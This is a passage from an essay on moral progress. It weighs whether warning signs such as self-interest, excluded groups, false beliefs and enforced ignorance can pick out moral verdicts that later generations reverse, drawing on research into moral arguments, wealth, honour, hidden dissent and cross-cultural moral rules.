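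Chosen ignorance is a clue to what people expect to find. If the woman in the pork example avoids the evidence because she thinks pigs probably feel as much as dogs, she already doubts her verdict by her own standards. Honest ignorance makes agreement weaker evidence for a verdict, but it does not suggest that the people who agree would be troubled by the truth.

An examiner who looks only for avoidance will therefore miss mistakes like the one about masturbation, where most people had nothing to avoid. The examiner might have caught that mistake with another marker, since eighteenth-century doctors falsely claimed that masturbation caused serious illness.

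Honest ignorance can also become ignorance that a person protects. Arpaly imagines Solomon, who grows up in a remote farming village where he never meets a woman who has studied science or philosophy. He believes that women are bad at abstract thinking, which is an honest mistake. He then goes to a modern university and meets female students and professors. If he still holds the belief after a few years there, Arpaly calls it prejudice. His answer to a question about women's abilities might be the same in both places, so an examiner would have to know what evidence he had seen.

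## Rival explanations: the reasons behind a verdict, and social change

Each of the four markers is a fault in how people judge, such as profiting from a verdict or refusing to look at the evidence. Other writers explain reversals without assuming that anyone judged badly. Some look at the kind of reason people give for a verdict, and others at social changes such as rising wealth.

American opinion about sex is a good test for both explanations. In 1973, about the same share of Americans told the General Social Survey that gay sex was always wrong as said so of adultery. By 2018, only about a third said this of gay sex, but about three-quarters still said it of adultery. Many churches had taught that both were wrong.

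### Arguments that persuade both sides

Pontus Strimling, Kimmo Eriksson, Irina Vartanova and their colleagues think that whether a moral verdict lasts depends on the kinds of argument people use to defend it. Adultery usually involves deceiving and hurting a spouse, which almost everyone thinks matters. People who condemn homosexuality more often appeal to purity, religion or tradition, which matter a great deal to some people and very little to others.

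The theory has four assumptions, which Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2022), in *How does political discussion frequency impact political moral opinions?*, set out roughly as follows:

1. People often hear arguments about moral issues, in conversation or in the media.
2. Arguments about harm, violence, fairness and liberty carry weight with nearly everyone, while arguments about authority, loyalty and purity carry weight mainly with conservatives.
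3. People agree about which kinds of argument support which opinion, whatever they think themselves.
4. An argument is more likely to change a person's mind if it is of a kind that she finds relevant.

Suppose liberals and conservatives meet in random pairs and discuss same-sex marriage. A liberal opponent may well change sides after hearing that it is unfair to let only some couples marry, but a liberal supporter probably won't after hearing that gay marriage is impure. Conservatives take both arguments seriously, so they switch in either direction about equally often. Support therefore grows first among liberals. Conservatives then meet more and more supporters and hear the fairness argument more often, so they move the same way, but more slowly.

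Jansson and Strimling (2025), in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, tested the idea behind this by giving 375 people moral arguments on nine issues. In the Institute for Futures Studies' *Built-in moral tilt in the public debate*, Strimling says that arguments about care and fairness can sway both liberals and conservatives, while arguments that are more conservative mostly persuade people who are already conservative.

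To find out which side of an issue has the better supply of widely accepted arguments, the researchers ask people a yes-or-no question, such as whether they favour the death penalty for murder. Participants tick the general arguments that support their own answer, for example that otherwise "someone is denied his or her rights". They then tick the arguments they would expect from someone who gave the opposite answer. If a participant thinks that harm and fairness support "yes" and that only liberty supports "no", she has ticked two of the four widely accepted kinds for one side and one for the other, so her score for "yes" is

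2/4 − 1/4 = 0.25.

The average over all participants is the opinion's argument advantage, which can run from −1 to 1. Eriksson and colleagues found that scores from liberals and conservatives were strongly correlated (r = 0.92), so the measure does not just reflect participants' own opinions, as it would if people simply ticked more arguments for their own side.

### How well the theory fits

The main test, in 2019, compared these scores with changes in American opinion on 74 issues since the General Social Survey began in 1972. According to the summary in *Testing Moral Argument Theory in a Developing Country* (Souza, 2020), the more liberal opinion had the argument advantage on 64 of the issues, the public moved towards the liberal side on 58, and differences in argument advantage explained about half of the variation in how opinion changed. In Stockholm University's *New scientific model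 can predict moral and political development*, Strimling says the theory can explain why opinion moved quickly on gay rights and more slowly on euthanasia and pornography, where both sides have powerful arguments.

In *Cognitive ability and ideology join forces in the culture war*, Eriksson, Vartanova and colleagues (2023) found an even closer fit on 35 policies from the same survey (r = 0.79). For instance, support for letting a woman have an abortion if she wants one rose from 35% in 1978 to 52% in 2018. Widely accepted arguments mostly count against removing a book in favour of homosexuality from the public library, and support for removing it fell from 40% in 1974 to 14% in 2018. The fit was looser on 27 questions from the American National Election Studies, another long-running poll (r = 0.61).

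The pattern also appears outside the United States. *Opinion Trends on Moral Issues* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2022) compared American and British opinion, and Souza reports that argument advantage predicted both the direction and the speed of change on 108 British questions. Souza's study used 24 issues from Brazilian polls, with argument scores from Brazilians recruited through Facebook, and also found that opinions with an argument advantage tended to gain support. The Brazilian result is a useful check because Brazil is poorer and more religious than Britain or the United States, though 24 issues is a small number.

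All these studies share the weakness that participants rated the arguments recently, after most of the change had happened. By then, gay Americans had spent decades demanding equal rights, and anybody who followed the news could have named fairness as an argument for same-sex marriage. An American in 1973 might not have connected fairness with homosexuality at all. If so, part of the argument advantage is a result of the change it is supposed to explain.

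A real forecast avoids this problem. Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022), in *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, published predictions before the next round of the General Social Survey came out. They estimated from past trends how fast opinion moves for a given argument advantage, and applied that rate to each issue. They expected an opinion with no advantage to stay where it was. When the results arrived in 2021, they could check 60 predictions, and had the direction right on 68% of them, compared with 50% for guessing. But their predictions explained only 13% of the variation in the size of the changes. The typical error was about 5.4 percentage points, hardly better than the 5.7 points from predicting no change, and a forecast that continued each issue's past trend did just as well as theirs.

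Strimling and colleagues point out that the period was unusually hard to predict. The pandemic had forced the survey to replace interviews with an online questionnaire, and the response rate fell from 60% to 17%. The murder of George Floyd and the attack on the Capitol probably also shifted opinion suddenly on race, policing and free speech for extremists. When the researchers left out the 14 questions closest to these events, they correctly predicted the direction of change for 76% of the rest and explained 39% of the variation. They chose these exclusions after seeing the data, so the higher figures deserve less trust. But the theory is about slow and steady pressure, so a test over ten or twenty years would be fairer than one over three.

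The theory also assumes that people can discuss moral questions. As Strimling says in Nautilus' *Is the Psychology of Greta Thunberg's Climate Activism Effective?*, "you also need to make sure that the questions are being discussed". The American officials who suppressed antislavery petitions and newspapers were blocking the process the theory describes. A verdict with very weak support could last a long time in such conditions.

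### Future-proof ethics

If some kinds of moral reason tend to win, perhaps we could adopt their conclusions early. Karnofsky (2022) proposes something like this in *Future-proof ethics*. He wants to make ethical decisions that will look better in hindsight than those conventional wisdom recommends. He doubts that common sense can guide us to them, because we largely absorb it from the people around us and it once approved of slavery. He suggests relying instead on utilitarianism, the view that we should aim for the greatest good of the greatest number, and sentientism, the view that any being matters ethically if it can feel pleasure or suffering.

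A person who applies a few principles consistently will sometimes reach conclusions that her neighbours find absurd, and later generations may accept some of them. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, argued in about 1785 that sex between men should not be a crime, and he thought that animal suffering mattered. But the method doesn't always work. John Stuart Mill, also a utilitarian, wrote in *On Liberty* that despotism was a legitimate way to govern "barbarians" if it improved them. He had spent most of his career working for the East India Company, which ruled much of India.

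A reader commenting on *Future-proof ethics* asked why anyone should want to agree with future moral views. A conservative Christian born hundreds of years ago might find today's society very sinful, and it is hard to see what would compel him to prefer today's views to his own. Perhaps morality has merely shifted, and will shift again towards accepting things we now find repugnant.

Karnofsky replies to objections of this sort in *"Moral progress" vs. the simple passage of time*. He wants to know how our decisions would look after a great deal of moral progress, which may differ from how they will look to people in 2300. This answers the reader, but it makes his proposal harder to test. If progress simply means change, the Christian's complaint still applies. If it means change towards greater happiness for all sentient beings, utilitarians will inevitably seem ahead of their time, because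 progress is being measured by their own principle. Karnofsky needs some other way to recognise progress, and Anderson's proposal to look at whether people changed their norms by learning something might provide one.

His principles would also sometimes conflict with a forecast based on argument advantage. Suppose a sheriff could prevent a deadly riot by framing an innocent man. A simple utilitarian calculation may favour framing him, but the arguments from fairness and liberty are strongly against it. If Strimling and colleagues are right, public opinion is unlikely to ever move towards the utilitarian answer. Animals raise a different difficulty, because a participant considering the argument that "someone suffers" has to decide for herself whether a pig counts as someone.

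### Wealth

The economist Robin Hanson thinks arguments have much less to do with changes in moral views. His Overcoming Bias post *Testing Moral Progress* responds to the philosopher Michael Huemer, who points out that views about slavery, torture, war and women's suffrage have been moving in the same liberal direction for centuries in nearly every country. Huemer infers that there are moral truths and that humanity is slowly learning them.

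Hanson gives three reasons to doubt this. If people were learning, their beliefs should change fastest when they are gaining experience or thinking hardest, so Huemer needs to explain why change has been so much faster in the last two centuries. People who learn rationally also learn from one another, so moral learning should spread around the world and leave few lasting differences between countries. And a rational learner's beliefs should not follow a steady trend, because if she could foresee that the evidence would move her towards a view, she would already have moved towards it.

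Hanson thinks wealth fits the facts much better. Studies of national values find two main ways in which countries differ, and one of them is closely related to average wealth. The values associated with wealth are more common in rich countries than in poor ones, become more common as a country grows richer, and show an unusual jump when a country's wealth does. Oddly, rich people within a country do not hold them more than poor people do. Hanson notes that other patterns also differ between individuals and societies. For instance, rich people save more than their poorer neighbours, but rich societies do not save more than poor ones. He guesses that wealth removes the fear that once made farmers accept stricter values than their foraging ancestors had, though he says nobody has to accept this part of the explanation.

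His point about steady trends is weaker than it looks, because it applies only to ideal reasoners. Real people can cling to a mistake for decades, as doctors did about the cause of stomach ulcers. People who profit from a mistake, or avoid hearing about it, will correct it late and gradually, and an outsider who knew the truth could predict which way their views would move. Huemer could therefore say that we should expect such a trend from biased people who are slowly learning.

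The differences between countries are harder for Huemer to explain, but wealth alone does not easily explain the differences between issues. Americans became much richer between 1973 and 2018, and over that period they largely stopped condemning gay sex but went on condemning adultery. Slavery is also hard to explain by wealth alone. The enslaved people of Haiti won their freedom by revolt in the 1790s, in a colony where sugar had made the planters very rich, and on the eve of the Civil War many of the richest Americans were slaveholders.

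The two accounts can be combined. Eriksson and colleagues accept that the prosperity that followed industrialisation may have started the process by changing people's moral values. Wealth might then explain why a society begins to care more about harm and fairness, and argument advantage might explain which of its verdicts are overturned. A society that grew rich without allowing open debate would help to distinguish the two accounts, since Hanson would expect its values to change even without it.

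### Honour

Kwame Anthony Appiah, whose three signs of a doomed practice came up in the discussion of chosen ignorance, offers another explanation in *The Honor Code* (2010). He argues that people who already know the case against a practice often give it up only when their ideas of honour change.

Duelling is one of Appiah's main examples. Gentlemen such as Wellington went on fighting duels in spite of the church and the law, because a man who refused a challenge lost the respect of other gentlemen. In Appiah's account, duelling declined when men of lower rank took it up, since it no longer showed that a man was a gentleman, and when newspapers began to mock it. Within a generation it had almost disappeared from Britain, although the moral arguments had hardly changed.

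Foot-binding in China lasted for about a thousand years. Mothers broke and bound the feet of young girls, partly because a girl with natural feet would struggle to marry well. Imperial bans in the seventeenth century failed. In 1898, the reformer Kang Youwei told the emperor that the custom was making foreigners laugh at China. Educated Chinese who had regarded bound feet as a mark of refinement came to see them as a national disgrace, and reformers set up societies whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. In Dingxian, a rural county south of Beijing, almost all girls had bound feet in 1889 and almost none did thirty years later.

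Appiah thinks the moral arguments against both practices were sound, and that honour gave people a motive to act on them. But honour was a reason to bind feet for centuries before it became a reason to stop, and some families still kill daughters in the name of honour for having sex outside marriage. A change in what people honour can therefore be a sign that a practice is at risk of being abandoned, but it doesn't show whether the practice is wrong.

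The marriage promises also show that a practice can continue after people have stopped believing in it. A mother who thought foot-binding cruel might still have bound her daughter's feet because she expected other families to insist on it, and an observer would have counted her as a supporter.

### Hidden dissent

The economist Timur Kuran built a theory around this kind of concealment, most fully in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). He calls it preference falsification, which means publicly expressing a view you don't hold, because of what others might do or think. When many people do this, each of them sees a consensus that barely exists.

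Suppose ten people all privately reject a verdict. The first will say so whatever happens. The second and third will each speak once two people have spoken. The fourth needs to hear three people first, the fifth needs four, and so on up to the tenth, who needs nine. Only the first person speaks, so the verdict seems to have 90% support. If the second person becomes slightly braver and will speak after hearing only one other, she joins the first. That is enough for the third to speak, then the fourth, and soon all ten have spoken. The apparent consensus has disappeared without anyone changing their moral opinion.

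Kuran applied this to the collapse of communist rule in Eastern Europe in 1989, which surprised nearly everyone, including many who took part. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) mention in *Misperceived Social Norms* that in 1968 most white Americans greatly overestimated how many other whites supported racial segregation.

Their own study concerns women's work in Saudi Arabia, where husbands usually have the final say on whether their wives take a job. They recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, in groups of 30 from the same area. On average, each man knew about half of the others in his group. In an anonymous questionnaire, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The men then guessed how many others in their group had agreed, and the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. About three-quarters of the men guessed too low.

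The researchers told a random half of the men the true number. All the men then chose between a gift card and signing their wives up for a job-matching app. About 32% of the informed men chose the app, compared with 23% of the uninformed men. Three to five months later, about 16% of the informed men reported that their wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the uninformed men. About 6% of the informed men reported that their wives had been to an interview, compared with 1% of the uninformed men. The study had too few men to show whether more wives had found work.

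The men might have given the researchers the answer they thought was expected. To check this, Bursztyn and colleagues surveyed about 1,500 married men across the country. When asked directly, 82% agreed with the statement. Some instead saw a list of policies and said only how many they supported, so nobody could tell which ones. By comparing their totals with those of men whose list left out women's work, the researchers estimated that 80% supported it, so the men seem to have been telling the truth.

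In another experiment, a survey company offered about 300 women a choice between a day's work from home and better-paid work interviewing people in shopping malls. Only 18% chose the malls, but the share was 15 percentage points higher among women the company had told about the national survey.

These results are good evidence that people can misjudge what their neighbours think and that correcting the mistake changes what they do, but they do not show that a consensus collapsed. The men also agreed with a fairly weak claim, since a man can think that women should be allowed to work and still believe that children suffer when their mothers work. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* describes a later survey of students in Riyadh that largely replicated the original finding but showed markedly different patterns on questions about the effects on families. Many more Saudi women have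 taken jobs since the experiment, but the government was changing the law at the same time, so it is hard to say how much misjudged norms had to do with the increase.

Hidden dissent can explain how quickly a consensus collapses, but not why people came to reject the verdict privately. They may have heard a good argument, become richer or met someone whom the verdict harmed.

### Unstable verdicts and mistaken ones

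These explanations differ most in what they imply about a verdict that is later reversed. If wealth changes values directly, people stopped approving of torture because they became safer, not because they lost an argument, and their descendants might approve of it again if they became poor and frightened. Someone who foresaw such a decline could correctly predict that the ban on torture would not last, but an examiner who took the ban out of an answer key for that reason would be removing one of its soundest items. Similarly, a good forecaster in ancient Rome would have predicted that the magistrate's verdict on slavery would last for centuries, even though it was wrong.

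Argument advantage may do better at finding mistakes, because it at least concerns reasons. If harm, fairness and liberty are the considerations that really matter, an opinion they support is more likely to be right. But that condition is a moral claim, and surveys about which arguments people accept cannot establish it. Someone who thinks loyalty or reverence matters for its own sake will say the public is being persuaded by the wrong things. For example, arguments from harm and fairness do little to support the verdict that it is wrong to use a stranger's corpse for target practice when he left no family and nobody will ever find out. That verdict may therefore be more fragile than it looks, but few people would call it a mistake.

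Hidden dissent affects how strongly agreement supports a verdict, though it isn't direct evidence about whether the verdict is true. If most of the people who publicly endorse a verdict privately reject it, the examiner has counted them on the wrong side. Examiners can check for hidden dissent fairly easily among living people, by asking them anonymously or with a list like the one in the Saudi survey.

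## Do the markers separate reversed verdicts from lasting ones?

Most of the evidence for the four markers comes from verdicts that people later gave up, such as the acceptance of slavery. Showing that the markers are warning signs also requires knowing how often they accompany verdicts that have lasted. They may be common there too, because for most of history a few powerful men made the rules and consulted hardly any of the people who lived under them.

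Medical researchers rate a test by its sensitivity, which is the share of ill people it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of healthy people it doesn't flag. *Study design* gives an example with 200 people, 40 of whom have a disease. The test is positive for 32 of the 40, so its sensitivity is 80%, and negative for 120 of the other 160, so its specificity is 75%.

A marker's sensitivity is the share of reversed verdicts it flags, and its specificity is the share of lasting verdicts it doesn't flag. We need both figures, because a marker that flags 80% of reversed verdicts doesn't separate the two groups if it also flags 80% of lasting ones. We therefore have to test each marker on lasting verdicts as well as reversed ones.

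### Rules that most societies share

The best evidence on lasting verdicts comes from anthropology. *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) tested the theory that morality is a set of solutions to problems of cooperation. The theory predicts that all societies will approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly, and respecting other people's property.

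The researchers used an archive of ethnographies, the accounts that anthropologists write after living in a community. They studied 60 societies from every region of the world. For each, the archive held at least 1,200 pages of reliable material, and a trained observer who knew the language had stayed for more than a year. They collected 3,460 paragraphs on ethics and related subjects, and recorded whether each presented any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad. Two of the researchers coded the paragraphs first. A third person, who did not know the hypothesis, then coded the 1,426 that seemed relevant. The two sets of codes agreed only moderately, and the three coders settled their differences by discussion.

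The researchers found 962 moral judgments, of which 961 were favourable. The exception was from Chuuk in Micronesia, where one ethnographer reported that people admired open theft because it showed dominance, though seven other paragraphs about Chuuk recorded approval of respecting property. The researchers found approval of respecting property in 90% of the societies, of helping relatives in 78%, of helping the group in 73%, of returning favours in 72%, of deference in 58%, of bravery in 53% and of fair division in only 15%. The low figures may partly reflect what anthropologists chose to write about, since the researchers found more of the rules in societies with more paragraphs in the archive.

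The researchers counted a bare mention of "property rights" or "family loyalty" as approval, which made approval easy to find. But this does not explain why they found almost no disapproval in accounts by hundreds of writers.

Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, extended the search to 256 societies. They listed words for each rule, such as "clan" for family and "ownership" for property, and had a computer count them in 9,653 paragraphs. They found signs of most of the rules in most societies, with only small differences between regions or between farmers, herders and hunter-gatherers.

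This method is much cruder than having people read the texts. Of 2,436 paragraphs already coded by hand, 138 expressed family values. The program flagged 110 of these and correctly passed over 1,829 of the remaining 2,298, so its sensitivity and specificity were both about 80%. But because so few paragraphs expressed family values, the other 469 that it flagged by mistake outnumbered the correct ones by about four to one. The program also does not distinguish praise from blame, so a society that thought helping one's family was bad would get the same score. The claim that approval is nearly universal therefore still depends on the earlier study.

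Neither study followed a society through time, and a verdict can be widespread without being durable. A similar survey two thousand years ago would presumably have found slavery in many places. In a comment printed with the 2019 paper, the psychologist Paul Bloom says no culture is morally indifferent to masturbation or homosexuality. If he is right, people everywhere can moralise something and some can still change their minds later.

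Old laws are better evidence on this point. UCF's *New study offers clues to origin of laws* describes how Daniel Sznycer and Carlton Patrick showed people in the United States and India offences from one of three legal codes, without the punishments. The codes included the Laws of Eshnunna, written in Mesopotamia about 3,800 years ago, and the Tang Code, from China about 1,400 years ago. The Conversation's *Intuitions about justice are a consistent part of human nature across cultures* reports that the ancient offences participants thought more serious tended to carry heavier legal punishments. The match was substantial but not perfect.

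These studies also provide little evidence of how the verdicts arose. Alfano and colleagues acknowledge that their archive cannot show how moral views differed within a society, for instance between men and women or rich and poor. An examiner can learn from it that people in most societies condemn theft, but not who had a say in that judgment. We have to turn to the history of particular societies to find that out.

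### Ten verdicts scored by one rule

The table below is the author's illustration, with five reversed verdicts and five lasting ones. It scores each verdict at a time and place where nearly everyone whose opinion counted shared it. A marker gets a "yes" only if there is historical evidence for the following:

- **Gain:** the people who made or enforced the verdict gained from it at the expense of a less powerful group. Confiscating a criminal's goods does not count, because the English crown did this for felonies in general, including murder.
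- **Not heard:** a group that the verdict affected more than it affected the judges had no vote, seat or right to testify where they decided it. Fear of admitting to a crime does not count, or murderers would be an unheard group.
- **False belief:** defenders of the verdict relied on a claim about the affected people that we now know to be false.
- **Chosen ignorance:** a law or official practice kept people from learning about the affected group or from hearing the case against the verdict.

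*Author's illustration: four markers in ten verdicts*

| Verdict | Where and when | Gain | Not heard | False belief | Chosen ignorance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reversed** | | | | | | |
| Slavery is permitted | American South, 1830s–1850s | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 |
| Women may not vote | Britain, 1820s–1830s | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 3 |
| Homosexual acts deserve punishment | England, 1885–1953 | No | No | Yes | Yes | 2 |
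| Lending at interest is forbidden | Western Europe, 1179–1312 | No | Yes | No | Yes | 2 |
| Suicide deserves punishment | England, 1500s–1600s | No | No | Yes | No | 1 |
| **Lasting** | | | | | | |
| Murder within the group is wrong | England, around 1700 | No | No | No | No | 0 |
| Theft is wrong | England, around 1700 | Yes | Yes | No | No | 2 |
| Perjury is wrong | England, around 1700 | No | No | No | No | 0 |
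| People should keep their promises | England, around 1700 | No | No | No | No | 0 |
| Parents should care for their children | England, around 1700 | No | Yes | No | No | 1 |

Some of these entries need defending. On votes for women, the false belief is James Mill's claim in his *Essay on Government* (1820) that the interests of almost all women were included in those of their fathers or husbands. But nobody stopped Parliament from hearing the other side. In 1832 Henry Hunt presented a woman's petition for the vote to the House of Commons, though other members joked about it.

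The rule does not count gay men in England as unheard, because they could vote if they hid their sexuality. Many readers will find this absurd. The evidence of the false belief is a 1953 speech in the Commons, in which the Home Secretary, David Maxwell Fyfe, said that homosexuals in general were a danger to others, especially the young. The evidence of ignorance is that police arrested a London bookseller, George Bedborough, in 1898 for selling Havelock Ellis's medical study of homosexuality.

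The Church condemned lending at interest through councils of clergy, where moneylenders had no seat. The Third Lateran Council of 1179 denied notorious lenders communion and Christian burial. The Council of Vienne, which ended in 1312, declared that anyone who persisted in saying such lending was no sin should be punished as a heretic. Scholars defended the ban with the doubtful claim that money is barren, but that claim was about money rather than the lenders.

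The table's entry on suicide is the most doubtful. The Essex clergyman John Sym wrote in 1637 that the devil drove people to kill themselves. The table treats this as a false belief that supported punishing suicide, but Sym may only have been explaining why people killed themselves. The crown could take a suicide's goods, but relatives could argue at the inquest that the dead person had been insane. David Hume withdrew an essay defending suicide from a book in the 1750s, apparently out of caution and not because of an official ban.

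The poor people whom the courts usually tried for theft could not vote, and a law of 1711 required most members of the House of Commons to own land that brought in at least £300 a year, or £600 for those who sat for counties. Children also had no say in what their parents owed them.

An examiner who flags every verdict in the table with any marker catches all five reversed verdicts (100% sensitivity), but also flags two of the five lasting ones, the care of children and the ban on theft (60% specificity). If she requires two or more markers, both figures are 80%, because she misses the reversed verdict on suicide but no longer flags the care of children. False belief is the best single marker, present in four of the reversed verdicts and none of the lasting ones. Gain is present in only two of the reversed verdicts.

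Ten verdicts are far too few to establish any of this. If the five verdicts with two or more markers were assigned at random to the two groups, at least four would land among the reversed verdicts about 10% of the time. Changing a single entry can also move a figure by 20 percentage points. For example, without the entry for Sym's devil, suicide would have no markers, and even the looser rule would miss it.

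The choice of cases is a worse problem. In medicine, a study that compares patients already known to be ill with a separate group of healthy people tends to make a test look too good. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that the patients are often "the sickest of the sick" and the others the "healthiest of the healthy". It cites a review of 184 studies in which this design overstated test performance about threefold, compared with studies that drew everyone from a single population. Slavery and the ban on murder are similarly extreme cases, and an examiner would need the markers for much less obvious ones.

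This design also cannot directly show how often a flagged verdict turns out to be reversed, because the table's author chose to include five reversed verdicts and five lasting ones. Hyde, Ukoumunne and colleagues (2016), in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers*, point out the same limitation for medical tests. They still used the design to study hearing tests for children starting school, because so few children had the condition they were looking for. Reversed verdicts may also be rare enough to make this design necessary, but nobody knows how rare they are.

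### Misses and false alarms

The people who enforced the bans on homosexual acts, suicide and lending at interest did not clearly profit from them, though someone can usually find a possible benefit. In 1989, for example, the economists Robert Ekelund, Robert Hébert and Robert Tollison argued that the medieval Church used its ban on interest to enrich itself. But popes and bishops needed loans too, and the ban could make them harder to get by frightening off lenders.

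All three bans had religious backing, and many supporters probably believed they were obeying God. The markers may miss sincere mistakes like these. Strimling and colleagues' theory of moral arguments may do better, at least for homosexual acts.

The law against theft is the clearest false alarm. Property owners made it without consulting thieves, but a poor man with one coat may need protection from thieves more than a rich man does, and people also condemn theft in societies that have no landowning parliament. One ethnographer wrote of the Tarahumara of northern Mexico that respect for others' property was "the keystone of all interpersonal relations". This suggests a check for any verdict that a marker has flagged. If societies without the fault reach the same verdict, the fault probably does not explain it. The verdict that slavery is acceptable would fail this check, since it is hard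 to find a society that reached it after giving the slaves an equal say.

The check does not help with deference to superiors, which Curry and colleagues found people approving of in 58% of the societies they surveyed. Wherever there are superiors, they gain from being obeyed and usually have the power to insist on it. Curry and colleagues think deference became moral because it settles disputes without a fight, which benefits the weaker side as well. They may be right, but superiors would also give this justification. The warning sign may be a false alarm, or approval of deference may yet be overturned, and we cannot tell which from the survey.

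Their theory does give a reason to expect fewer markers in lasting verdicts. Under it, moral rules help people in situations where both sides can gain. A rule that people should return favours leaves nearly everyone better off, so nobody has much need to silence its critics or invent stories about its victims. Slavery mostly took from one group and gave to another, so slaveholders had to protect it from the people who lost.

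### What exactly lasted?

Whether a moral verdict has lasted can depend on how it is described. The Tang Code's penalty for beating a man to death in a brawl was strangulation or a fine of 120 units of copper. According to The Conversation, a master who killed an innocent slave faced a year of penal servitude or a fine of 20 units. Modern participants thought killing the slave was a very serious offence. The ban on murder has lasted since the Tang dynasty, but the view that a slave's death counted for less has not. Similarly, under a Virginia law of 1669, a master who killed a resisting slave while punishing him had not committed a felony.

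People have also disagreed about which killings are wrongful. *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* reports that in many societies with blood revenge, a victim's family may kill in return even if the first death was accidental or in self-defence. Alfano and colleagues quote an ethnographer who wrote that the Pashtun considered a revenge murder the right response to a serious insult. All these people could agree that murder is wrong, because "murder" means a killing that is not justified. We learn little from their agreement unless we know which killings they had in mind. Killing is not one of the seven rules that Curry and colleagues tested, and they left truth-telling for later research, so the table's entries on murder and perjury have less support from their survey than the other three.

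The evidence on theft has the same weakness. The coding instructions in the 2019 study described respect for property as not stealing "from your group at least". Alfano and colleagues found a writer who said that the Bedouin were proud of taking an enemy's cattle and did not regard it as robbery. Curry and colleagues also noticed that societies differed in who could own what, including whether people could own each other. A Virginia planter could have agreed with everyone in the survey that we should respect property, and then concluded that helping a slave escape was theft.

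A narrower description can also turn a false alarm into a correct one. In 1699, the English Parliament made stealing goods worth five shillings from a shop a capital crime, and by the 1830s it had abolished that penalty. The two markers in the law of theft were misleading about whether theft is wrong, but they would have been a good reason to doubt that shoplifters should hang. The duty to keep promises has a similar history. Until 1875, an English worker who broke a contract with his employer could go to prison, while an employer who broke one usually only had to pay.

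As in the experiment on the motorcyclist's lawsuit, people's interests may affect how they apply a rule more than the rule itself. In their comment on the 2019 paper, Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban describe an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as another to earn money. The player who did more work thought it fairer to divide the money in proportion to the work, and the other thought equal shares were fairer. If this is typical, general rules will look durable and free of markers, while the particular verdicts people reach under them will look much less durable.

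The table favours the markers because two of its reversed verdicts name the people they harm, slaves and women, while its lasting ones are general rules about everybody. An unheard group is easier to find when the verdict mentions one. We could avoid this, and avoid choosing the clearest cases by hand, by taking every offence in a single legal code, such as the Tang Code, with the victim and the punishment included. Historians could then record which verdicts later generations kept and score every verdict for the markers. This would still leave out verdicts that never became law, and the historians would often know which ones had been reversed.

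### More than a sign of low status?

Slaves and women had lower status than the people who judged them. Low-status people are easier to exploit and ignore, and few people will correct a false story about them. The markers may therefore show only that a verdict concerns a low-status group, which an examiner could establish without studying anyone's motives.

A simpler rule would flag any verdict that mainly concerns such a group. In the table, it would flag slavery, women's votes and homosexual acts among the reversed verdicts, and theft and the care of children among the lasting ones. Its sensitivity and specificity would both be 60%, compared with 80% for two or more markers. But the markers' advantage is small, because the two rules disagree about only two verdicts. The markers correctly flag the ban on interest, which also applied to rich Italian bankers, and correctly leave the care of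 children unflagged. It is also unclear whether gay men belong on the list, since the verdict itself caused much of their low status. A gay nobleman, for example, had high status until somebody exposed him.

A better test would hold status constant by comparing different verdicts about the same group. Nineteenth-century British children had no say in whether they worked in cotton mills or, later, in whether they went to school. Adults once accepted that young children could work long hours in mills. Mill owners profited from this, and the writer Andrew Ure claimed in 1835 that the children he saw there were like "lively elves" whose work resembled a sport. Parliament made schooling compulsory in 1880, which deprived employers of cheap labour and poor parents of their children's wages. Later generations rejected the verdict on mill work but kept the one on schooling. An examiner could not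 have told the two verdicts apart just by knowing that both concerned children, but mill work had three markers and compulsory schooling had one.

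## Could the markers be read before the reversal?

A marker is useful as a warning only if someone could have recognised it before the consensus was overturned. But anyone who scores slavery or child labour for the markers already knows that both came to be condemned. This knowledge can affect which markers people propose, which cases they test them on and what they notice in the sources.

### Knowing the ending

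In 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and told some of them how it had ended, giving different people different endings. They tended to rate the ending they had heard as more likely, even when he asked them to answer as if they had not heard it. Similarly, a historian who knows that slavery was abolished may notice one letter in which a planter expresses unease about it and overlook a hundred that express none.

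Hindsight can also produce markers that mean nothing. Suppose somebody wants a feature that separates five reversed verdicts from five lasting ones, and that a worthless feature turns up in any verdict half the time, like a coin landing heads. The chance that it sorts at least nine of the ten correctly is only 11 in 1,024. But a person who has read a lot of history can think of many features. If she tries 100 unrelated ones, the chance that at least one does this well by luck is

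1 − (1 − 11/1024)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 66%.

The four markers are better than this, because there is a reason to expect each to matter. But the philosophers who proposed them were thinking of slavery, so slavery cannot also count as a test the markers passed.

Prohibition is a more useful case because the reversal was itself reversed. In 1900, most American states allowed people to sell and drink alcohol. Brewers and saloon owners profited, most wives of heavy drinkers could not vote, and many people believed whisky was good medicine. Someone who found these three markers and predicted a reversal would have looked right in 1920, when the national ban began, and wrong after 1933, when the country repealed it.

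### Who decides what was an error

People alive today decide which past verdicts were errors, so a marker that picks out the verdicts we reject will look successful even if we are wrong to reject some of them. A bishop from the Council of Vienne, for example, might say that modern societies approve of lending at interest because bankers became rich enough to win the argument.

We can avoid this circularity by asking only whether a verdict changed, but passing that test shows only that a marker predicts change.

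A partial solution is to score the new verdict as well as the old one. Former slaves took part in the argument that ended American slavery, and the verdict against slavery did not depend on stories about how happy slaves were. If the new verdict has fewer markers than the old one, that is some reason to think the change was a correction, and we can compare the markers without first deciding which verdict is true. This method still assumes that people judge better when they hear from those affected.

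### Reading the markers from inside

People who have avoided a subject for years seldom remember deciding to avoid it. If asked in 1850 why he knew so little about the plantations that grew his cotton, a Massachusetts mill owner would probably have said he was too busy to learn about them.

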